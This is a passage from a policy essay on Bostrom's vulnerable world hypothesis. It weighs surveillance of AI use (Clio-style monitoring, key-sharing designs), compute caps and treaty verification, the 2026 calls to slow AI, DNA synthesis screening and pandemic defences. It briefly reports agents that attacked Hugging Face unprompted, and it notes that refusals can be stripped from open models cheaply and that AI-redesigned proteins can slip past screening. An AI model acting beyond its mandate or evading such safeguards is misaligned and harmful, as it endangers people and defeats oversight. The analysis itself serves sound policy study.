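Some critics reject the conclusion even if preventing catastrophe is all that matters. They argue that a government with the power to prevent one might not use it for that, and that its first concern would be to stay in office. Because new industries create rich, independent people who could challenge it, the government might suppress useful inventions, including ones that protect against attack. It would also have reason to keep the most destructive weapons for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might retain a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from breaking away. These critics prefer to leave decisions about research to many separate scientists, companies and funders, so that a single mistake doesn't bind everyone.

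The point about incentives is strong, particularly against a single world government with no rival to expose its failures. The alternative of separate decisions is less convincing against a Type-1 vulnerability. It limits the damage from a bad rule, but it also lets one laboratory publish what all the others have decided to withhold.

### In whose name

A related criticism concerns who would decide that humanity is in danger. The political scientist Nathan Sears thought that the usual language of national security could make threats to civilization worse, and his *Existential security* (2020) proposed a security policy that would protect humankind as a whole instead. Hobson and Corry's *Existential security* (2023) welcomed the attempt but doubted that changing what a policy protects would change how governments behave. In their field, calling something a security matter means claiming that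 it justifies exceptional measures, and states have been the ones making that claim. Hobson and Corry fear that a dominant group would pursue its own interests while "posing as humanity", and they note that people have committed a great deal of violence in the name of civilization.

They also distinguish threats, which are direct and can end, from risks, which are only conditions that make harm possible. Emergency measures against a risk may therefore never have a natural end. Hobson and Corry cite Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic sign of where uncritical thinking about security can lead.

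Ćirković thinks they misread Bostrom, who supports harsh measures only in proportion to the danger. He is right about the paper's conclusion, but parts of the paper support their concern. Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to be so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He adds that this capacity need not rely only on "fully legitimate means". He is describing what would suffice, not what he would like, but a superpower that used his argument would presumably say that its rule protected humanity.

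Other responses to the hypothesis say less about surveillance. *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (Liedo and Rueda, 2021) asks whether technologically enhanced people would still be vulnerable, and mentions Bostrom's paper only in a footnote. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* argues that civilization could collapse without any black ball, because ordinary technologies come to depend on one another so much that a failure in one can bring down the rest.

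Manheim calculates the chance of failure for a system that needs every one of its parts as one minus the product of each part's chance of working. The formula also applies to surveillance. If a global network depended on 20 parts, from power supplies to data links, and each was out of action 0.1 per cent of the time, the network would be down about 2 per cent of the time, or a week a year. An attacker who needed months would still have to act on many days when the network was working, but one who could finish in an afternoon might only have to wait for a failure.

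### Limiting what the watchers learn

Bostrom's technical answer to the danger of abuse is structured transparency, which means designing a monitoring system so that each party learns only what it legitimately needs and the system can't operate unless several independent parties agree. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to this, but he leaves open how likely it is in practice.

Applied to the monitoring of AI use, a design might work like this:

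1. Software on sealed servers analyses every conversation, and no person can read the text.
2. The servers release statistics about large groups of users, such as the share who ask about medicine.
3. If a conversation matches a short list of grave dangers, such as help with a pandemic agent, the servers produce an encrypted alert and delete the rest after a fixed time.
4. Five bodies, for instance the provider, a court, a regulator, a civil-liberties group and a foreign partner, each hold part of the key. An alert opens only if at least three of them agree.
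5. Each opening adds an entry to a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence, and outside auditors check the log.

The number of key-holders who must agree matters a great deal. Suppose each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when an alert comes in.

| Key-holders who must agree | Chance that corrupt holders can open alerts by themselves | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
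|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three authorities to open an alert makes abuse about twelve times less likely than trusting a single body with a 10 per cent chance of corruption. But they would then fail to open 0.86 per cent of alerts in time, whereas letting through just one attack a century, in the earlier example, meant missing no more than 0.08 per cent. Requiring two meets that standard but gives almost no protection against abuse. Better staffing would improve both figures, so the conflict isn't absolute, but a system that must never miss an attack leaves little room for any authority to refuse to open an alert.

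With 1.2 million false alarms a year, the key-holders would also have to review more than 3,000 alerts a day, and they would soon be approving most of them without reading them.

### Clio and what followed it

The statistical part of this design already exists. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, which shows the company how people use Claude without employees reading their conversations. Claude extracts a few features from each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio groups conversations with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out personal details. Clio discards groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information before anyone sees them.

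Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on thousands of made-up conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the pattern of topics with about 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In a million real conversations, the largest group, more than a tenth of the total, was about building websites and apps.

The company also compared Clio's groups with the output of its safety classifiers. The classifiers had missed some harmful requests that involved translation, and had wrongly flagged people seeking advice on their CVs and players of the game Dungeons & Dragons. Clio also exposed a network of accounts producing search engine spam, which was visible only in the pattern across accounts because each conversation looked harmless.

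Anthropic removed those accounts, so it could trace a pattern back to the people behind it for safety work. Clio's privacy therefore depends partly on the company's rules about who may make that connection. The privacy checks also rely on Claude's judgement of what counts as private, which helps but does not guarantee privacy.

Since February 2025, Anthropic has used Clio for its Economic Index, which estimates the work tasks for which people use Claude. The same month, it described a related method for monitoring AI agents that operate computers. The software summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries to find harms that are visible only across many interactions, such as click farms. Reviewers can trace a suspicious summary back to its source. In 2025 a group of Google researchers proposed Urania, an alternative to Clio that uses differential privacy, which adds random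 noise so that the published result would be almost the same if any one conversation were missing. This gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy that Clio lacks, but the results are somewhat less detailed.

Differential privacy can't identify a lone attacker, because it is meant to hide any one person's contribution. A system that must report individuals needs a separate channel for severe matches, and current practice falls far short of that design. Anthropic's own staff decide whether to send a user's messages to the police, even if the threat is against the company itself, as it was in Namyangju.

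### When the rules change

A system like this would make it much harder for a curious employee to read a stranger's conversations, or for a police force to search them secretly for petty crimes. It might also reduce self-censorship, but only among people who understood and trusted the safeguards.

Withholding names would do little to protect a minority from a government that wanted to monitor it, because statistics about groups are enough for that. A ministry that learned of a sudden rise in questions about strikes in one city could send in the police without knowing who had asked them.

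The list of grave dangers could also be expanded to cover legitimate activity, because an entry for organising a protest is technically no different from an entry for growing a virus. Critics of Apple's abandoned photo-scanning plan objected that governments could demand that other pictures be added to its list. Publishing the list of dangers would let everyone see such additions, but it would also tell attackers what to avoid. Auditors can use cryptography to prove that a secret list hasn't changed, but the public would still have to trust the auditors about what it contained.

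Above all, the safeguards work only while the government respects them. Five key-holders are no longer independent if one party appoints them all or a new law makes refusal a crime. Even a company with no bad intentions can change its terms, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models.

Some measures would slow a hostile government down. The law could make the system shut down unless parliament renews it every year by a large majority, and some key-holders could live abroad. Deleting conversations after a month would help most, because a new government would inherit only the last month's conversations, not an archive of everything people had said before the rules changed. None of these measures would stop a government that controlled parliament and the police from keeping everything from then on.

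The most durable protection is not to install the sensors. A government can rewrite privacy rules quickly, but putting cameras on 8 billion people would take years, which would give opponents time to organise. A standby system like Bostrom's would remove that delay because the sensors would already be in place.

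## Capping AI capability instead

A capability cap is an enforced limit on how capable AI systems may become. It is meant to prevent anyone from building a system that could tell its users how to cause a catastrophe. If no such system existed, a society would not need pervasive surveillance of AI use. The authorities would watch the few organisations that could build such a system, and everyone else could use weaker AI in private. The fourth step of the argument from failed knowledge bans to pervasive surveillance assumes that a cap like this would fail.

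Nielsen expects refusals and other guardrails to fail, so he thinks the danger lies in the power of the systems themselves. If he is right, making AI behave better would not remove the danger, but limiting what anyone may build might remove it.

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so regulators would need to limit something they can measure in advance. Most proposals choose the computing power used in training. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide.

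### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They mainly fear that people would lose control of a superintelligence, and they cite terrorist misuse of AI as a further reason for a halt. They therefore set the treaty's limits to address a different danger from the one in Bostrom's argument.

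The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took. For a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to show its code and data to an international technical body. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs of fewer than 10²² operations would need no approval.

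People could keep using the models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit as of mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can take back the published ones. The treaty would ban further training of an old model only beyond 10²³ operations. That would stop a developer from making it much stronger, but it would not stop an attacker from removing its refusals, which Esvelt estimates costs a few hundred dollars. At $3 an hour for a suitable chip, $300 buys about 4×10²⁰ operations, less than a two-hundredth of the 10²³ limit.

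To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. It would update its register of these clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Governments would look for undeclared clusters through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies. Smaller clusters could stay where they are because they are too slow to matter much. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

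Scher and colleagues would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without such a ban, better algorithms would let developers build stronger models within the same computing limits.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council in charge, and each would have a veto. Countries that stayed outside would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and, if necessary, measures to "disrupt" the project.

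### Checking that nobody cheats

The United States and China would not stop training large models on trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the ways they could check on each other and interviewed 18 experts. An inspector has to confirm that declared computing went to the declared purpose and that no undeclared data centre exists. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

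- security features inside AI chips that record traces of what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for instance, power use, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary espionage.

The methods that rely on people are nearly ready, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. The technical methods could be more exact, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of them. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on the problems they list. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, which is encouraging but well short of a working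 system.

They also studied only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed treaty's limit, and a thousand would reach the limit in 12 days. The best-studied methods therefore suit a looser cap than the one Scher and colleagues want. For smaller projects, their treaty would depend heavily on finding the chips and sending inspectors.

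### Who is watched

Under this treaty, governments would watch chip makers, the owners of large clusters, and the people able to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of these people. Monitoring AI use means examining the conversations of everyone who uses it, about 1.2 billion people in the earlier example. Even if governments watched 50,000 researchers, that would be one for every 24,000 AI users.

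Using software to read conversations would also raise many false alarms, which a cap largely avoids. An inspector who finds 5,000 undeclared chips doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions, and hobbyists don't own that many.

The few people being monitored would face much more scrutiny than chatbot users do. Governments could spy on researchers and question them about their work. Better lie detectors might make these interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that they would be open to abuse. In data centres that serve the public, devices that record what the chips do might also reveal more than verification requires, including users' conversations. Baker and colleagues want the analysis to keep such data confidential, and they would limit verification to very large projects partly for this reason.

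### How the limits wear away

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing, so a fixed limit on computing allows stronger models every year. The table shows how the training requirement for a system that needs 10²⁵ operations today would change over three years if it fell by a factor of 3, 6 or 16 each year. The training times assume 16 H100s running at full speed, and real training might take twice as long.

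| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 20 years | Banned |
| 3 times | 4×10²³ | 9 months | Needs approval |
| 6 times | 5×10²² | 5 weeks | Needs approval |
| 16 times | 2×10²¹ | 2 days | Free to anyone |

At the slowest of these rates, a system ten times over the limit would drop below it in about two years and need no permission after a little more than six. At the fastest, it would need no permission after two and a half years.

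Scher and colleagues take the factor of 3 from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, the computing needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, or 6 to 150 over three years. The study covered models up to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, which is only loosely related to whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

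The factors of 6 and 16 lie above that range, but progress may have sped up since. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in late 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR did not measure savings in computing. If those savings also came twice as fast, a factor of 3 a year would become 9.

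A cap could slow gains in computing efficiency, since researchers often need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. But large gains can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start. Models can also do better by using more computing on each answer, which a limit on training doesn't count.

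### A second knowledge ban

Governments could respond by lowering the limits as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, governments would have to cut the largest permitted private cluster from 16 H100s to about half of one within three years. A couple of high-end gaming cards can match that, so enforcement would move from data centres into people's homes. Scher and colleagues write that consumer computers will eventually become dangerous if nothing interrupts the trend. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

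This is why proponents of a cap want to ban research into better algorithms. But that is itself a knowledge ban, with the same weaknesses that led to the argument for surveillance. Thousands of people already know the field, the main idea behind an improvement may fit in a short paper, and scientists in a country outside the treaty can discover it independently.

The ban may tolerate leaks better than a ban on weapon recipes, because a leaked algorithm is useless without enough chips, just as a leaked bomb design is useless without fissile material. The treaty can survive many leaks as long as the algorithms still need a large number of chips. But every leak lowers that number, and once an ordinary computer is enough, controlling chips no longer protects anyone.

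AI systems could also do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model that can substantially automate AI development already exists, governments would have to control how people use models as well as limit training, which they say would take more invasive measures. The same is true of a model that could directly help cause a catastrophe. In either case, if the cap comes too late, governments would also have to monitor AI use, which for an open-weight model means monitoring the machines people run it on.

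It is unclear whether that point has passed. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. The companies that reported this keep most of their models closed, so governments could still control those models through a handful of firms. Governments will lose that option once someone openly releases a model with similar abilities.

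### Costs and replies

A cap would deprive people of any benefits of stronger AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, would leave many people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. They reply that existing models would remain available, and that the treaty allows exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars. The exceptions help less if the cures would come from general systems with deep knowledge of biology, which are also the systems most likely to have the knowledge needed to make a pathogen.

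Scher and colleagues admit that a regime able to track chips, inspect training and follow researchers could serve authoritarian ends. They mainly answer that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence would leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and shared control would reduce the danger. This comparison will persuade only someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. To someone who doubts that, the regime would give the two governments on the council a veto over a whole branch of science with little benefit.

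The regime would still be much less useful for oppression than Bostrom's cameras, because a government wouldn't learn from it who its opponents are or what they say to one another.

Countries would have a strong incentive to cheat, because one that kept training while others stopped could gain a large military and economic advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Cheating gets easier every year as computing requirements fall, and because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, a member could break out quickly. They estimate that destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries perhaps a decade of warning, but they judged that it would cost too much.

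The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that governments have real leverage over frontier AI because it depends on large amounts of computing from a specific set of suppliers. Its author is much less optimistic about international limits than about domestic ones.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to think that the United States would lose less by slowing down alone than people assume. Chinese companies learn from American models, partly by training on their outputs. The newsletter estimates that they are six to seven months behind with this help and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without it. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy. This supports a temporary American slowdown, but it gives little support to a cap that has to hold for decades, because a country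 that trails by a year can still reach the capabilities the cap is meant to prevent.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Many of them were asking for much less than a halt. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one reading of the word that compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not strapping a rocket to it.

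The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned the request into rules that the United States could adopt alone. The strictest would require companies to spend all their computing on serving customers, which would stop them from training new models. A milder rule would reserve 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the companies must publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Another would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors inside the companies would check compliance, so none of these rules would require anyone to read customers' conversations.

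In his September essay, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, moved closer to this position. He cited the acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time making their systems safe.

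In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out principles for a US law. One principle would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successors. Another comes closer to a capability cap. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than limit computing power. He would let a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposed no values for them.

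Capability thresholds don't weaken as algorithms improve, because they apply to what a model can do, however little computing its training took. But an agency can measure capability only once a model exists, or at least once its training is well under way, and by then someone could steal or publish it. Amodei's condition also assumes that safety measures stay attached to the model, which is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers but not for an open-weight one.

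Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He would rather limit the computing that companies spend on AI research than rely on capability thresholds. The project's model suggests that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by only three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that proposals of this size would delay dangerous capabilities without preventing them.

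Anthropic also announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay holds back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, and that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

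techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sceptical case that outsiders can't check the delay, because they never saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The blog's author does believe that the company moved something, since its stock-market prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could do some of the checking. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If friendly evaluators have this much trouble, inspectors from a rival power would have more.

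The US government opposes a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump treats AI as a contest with China and that he and his allies dismiss AI companies' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Congress is divided and has done little. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the government met the main AI companies in early December to discuss their voluntary safety accord. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and the White House said they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. These commitments do not limit how capable a model may be.

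Opinion could change after a disaster. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rival governments cooperated quickly, and Garekar thinks major legislation is unlikely before a serious incident. But if the incident were an attack planned with an open-weight model, a cap on future training would come too late to withdraw the model.

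## Guarding materials, building defences and accepting what remains

If a dangerous model is already public, a society still has choices short of watching everyone who might run it. It can guard the materials an attacker needs, so that knowledge alone isn't enough. It can build defences that limit the harm when an attack goes ahead. It can also tolerate some risk, if the steps needed to remove it would be worse than the risk itself. People who prefer "resilience" to surveillance often mean a mixture of all three, but the measures fail for different reasons, and only toleration requires a judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

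### Checking DNA orders

Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires the DNA, which laboratories often order online from specialist companies. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and other careful suppliers screen orders. Software compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

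The company learns what its customer wants to make, but not what the customer has read or asked an AI system. A student who asks a chatbot about viruses out of curiosity never encounters the check. The check also applies whether an attacker got the method from a monitored chatbot, an open-weight model or a library.

Checks on synthetic DNA orders were mostly voluntary for two decades. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and by the middle of that decade private companies had written screening software for suppliers that wanted it (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Gammack points out that, in a voluntary system, a supplier that skips the checks has lower costs and may win the orders that others turn away. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled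 an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules on buying synthetic DNA and RNA. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes them. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy these materials only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), down from 200 in the 2024 guidance. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and its eligibility for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

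Current American rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market, and major American suppliers have backed such legislation. Other countries set their own rules, but in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt the checks without a treaty.

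Several biologists welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt's concern that an attacker could spread short orders among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence.

In October 2025, researchers reported that AI software could redesign some proteins so that their sequences passed the screening programs, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers ran the test entirely on computers, and nobody showed that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

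*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applies to the suppliers that screen, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would meet an effective check 72 per cent of the time. If suppliers only refused such orders, the attacker could try elsewhere, and would have an 81 per cent chance of finding one that filled the order within five attempts. The duty to report flagged orders therefore matters at least as much as the refusal, because it gives the police a 72 per cent chance of hearing about the first attempt.

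### Machines in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesizers let researchers print short pieces of DNA in their own laboratories, where no supplier checks what they make. Bostrom proposed in 2019 that people should not be free to buy these machines. A few companies would make DNA for everyone else, and governments could monitor them closely. An attacker could then not avoid the checks by owning the equipment. However, researchers would face delays and depend on those companies, and a corrupt employee at a single provider could do a great deal of damage.

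The American policy instead lets laboratories keep buying the machines, but a new machine must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. The rule doesn't cover machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it, and Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing them.

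Bostrom values this kind of control mostly as a way to gain time. A new dangerous technique may require special equipment and training, so that for several years only people in certain laboratories can use it. Background checks on those people would reduce the risk during that period, but the controls stop working once the technique gets easier.

### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom thinks restricting materials works against some moderate threats. It fails if too many parts of the economy need the materials, or if they are already everywhere when someone discovers the dangerous use, as glass and metal are in his easy-nukes case.

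Synthetic DNA is harder to guard than uranium but easier than glass. Although thousands of laboratories need it, a limited number of companies make it, and they can inspect every order. However, Monrad and colleagues report that screening only gene-length orders is already inadequate because new techniques can assemble genomes from short fragments, and they accept that screening could become less useful than they had hoped.

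People can also change the recipe. In 2006 a new US law put cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, behind pharmacy counters and made buyers show identification. Seizures of small home laboratories fell at first, but large producers in Mexico later switched to a method that doesn't use pseudoephedrine. An AI system that is good at chemistry or biology could make such substitutions faster, so general AI can weaken controls on materials as well as bans on knowledge.

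Monrad and colleagues have responded by widening the list of things to guard. Sentinel Bio's new programme covers contract research companies, automated laboratories, live pathogens and plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. It also wants to combine signs of misuse from these sources and pass them to the police. Combined records would reveal far more than a single DNA order, because they would connect a person's purchases, equipment and laboratory work. This would put a profession under surveillance rather than a whole population. But the surveillance would widen with each ingredient added to the list, and it would cover everyone if the list ever included glass, metal and batteries.

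### Limiting the harm

Defence and recovery start from the assumption that some attacks will get through. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm an AI capability causes at a given level of spread. A society can avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. With a pathogen, DNA screening helps to avoid the attack, clean air defends against infection, and treatment is a remedy. They recommend repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses and putting them into practice. They see adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models, which they expect to become harder to maintain as more developers can build advanced systems.

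The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, go further and make resilience the main policy. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, since the restrictions would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on companies whose failure would affect everyone. They argue that a model usually can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one without knowing the context. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, so mail filters and browsers offer better protection, because they can stop the fraud where it reaches its victim.

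The argument is convincing for fraud, where a society can survive thousands of failures and learn from them, but less convincing for a single release that could kill a billion people. It also assumes slow change. Amodei's account of AI's acceleration in 2026 makes that assumption less safe, although faster progress in laboratories need not mean faster adoption elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes both the "normal technology" view and the view that AI may become an autonomous power. It recommends building resilience whichever view is right, but warns that resilience should not excuse risks that governments could have prevented upstream.

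Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, observes in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that a new capability starts out expensive and confined to a few leading developers, then becomes cheap and spreads. She calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare for when anyone can have the capability.

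In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on Epoch AI's general index and by somewhat longer in hacking. That can be enough time to fix software, as companies showed when they repaired their DNA screening programs, but it is too short for most public works and most laws. The White House issued its DNA policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's order, and the rules need another 11 months to take full effect. Preparations on that scale have to begin before a dangerous capability exists, when nobody can be certain that it will.

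In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for building defences early. He calls his programme "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defensive but also for decentralised and democratic. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour the defender, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, and he prefers those that work without a central authority. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is also to bring protective inventions forward and hold dangerous ones back. But Buterin wants to avoid the strong central powers that Bostrom thinks a general solution may require.

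Buterin, a strong advocate of defence, has since acknowledged that it might not keep up. In a follow-up published in January 2025, he suggested legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would consider a way to cap AI capability by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 per cent or more for a year or two.

### A pathogen, step by step

Suppose an attacker infects 10 people with a virus, and every infected person infects three others five days later. There would be about 7,300 new infections on day 30 and 5.3 million on day 60. After about three months, the virus would be running out of people to infect. Each defence in the table interrupts a different step.

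| Step | Defence | What it changes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virus spreads unnoticed | Routine genetic sequencing of wastewater and patient samples | The response starts earlier | Countries without laboratories, or a pathogen that looks harmless in the data |
| People breathe it in | Air filters, germ-killing far-ultraviolet lamps, masks | Each case infects fewer people | Infection by touch, food or insects |
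| Infected people fall ill | Vaccines and treatments | Fewer people catch it, fall ill or die | The months it takes to make and deliver enough doses |
| Essential workers die or stay at home | Stores of good protective equipment | Food, power and hospitals keep running | Stocks run out |

If laboratories notice the virus on day 30 instead of day 60, the outbreak will be about 700 times smaller when detected, but it may still be too large to contain by finding and isolating every case. Vaccine developers can also start work a month earlier.

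Clean air works before anyone knows there is an outbreak. If it stopped half of all infections, each infected person would infect 1.5 others, and there would be about 1,300 new infections on day 60 instead of 5.3 million. If it stopped 70 per cent, each infected person would infect fewer than one other, and the outbreak would die out after about 100 cases. These percentages are assumptions, because nobody has shown that filters and lamps can achieve them across a whole society, where many infections happen at home and at close range.

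The first Covid vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. If a new virus were detected on day 30, a 100-day vaccine would arrive on day 130. If each person still infected three others, nearly everyone would already have caught the virus. If clean air had halved the spread, there would have been about 1.1 million infections by then, and the vaccine could prevent most further infections. A vaccine developed at the Covid pace would arrive on day 356, but even the slowed virus would have reached a billion people by about day 215. In this example, neither halving the spread with clean air nor the fast vaccine is enough alone, but together they might be.

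These defences work without identifying the attacker, guessing anyone's intentions or reading conversations. Wastewater pools traces from thousands of people, so a laboratory can detect a virus in a city without learning who has it. Testing and quarantine are more intrusive, but they can end when the outbreak does. The defences would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if no black ball exists. The World Health Organization attributes about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 to the Covid pandemic.

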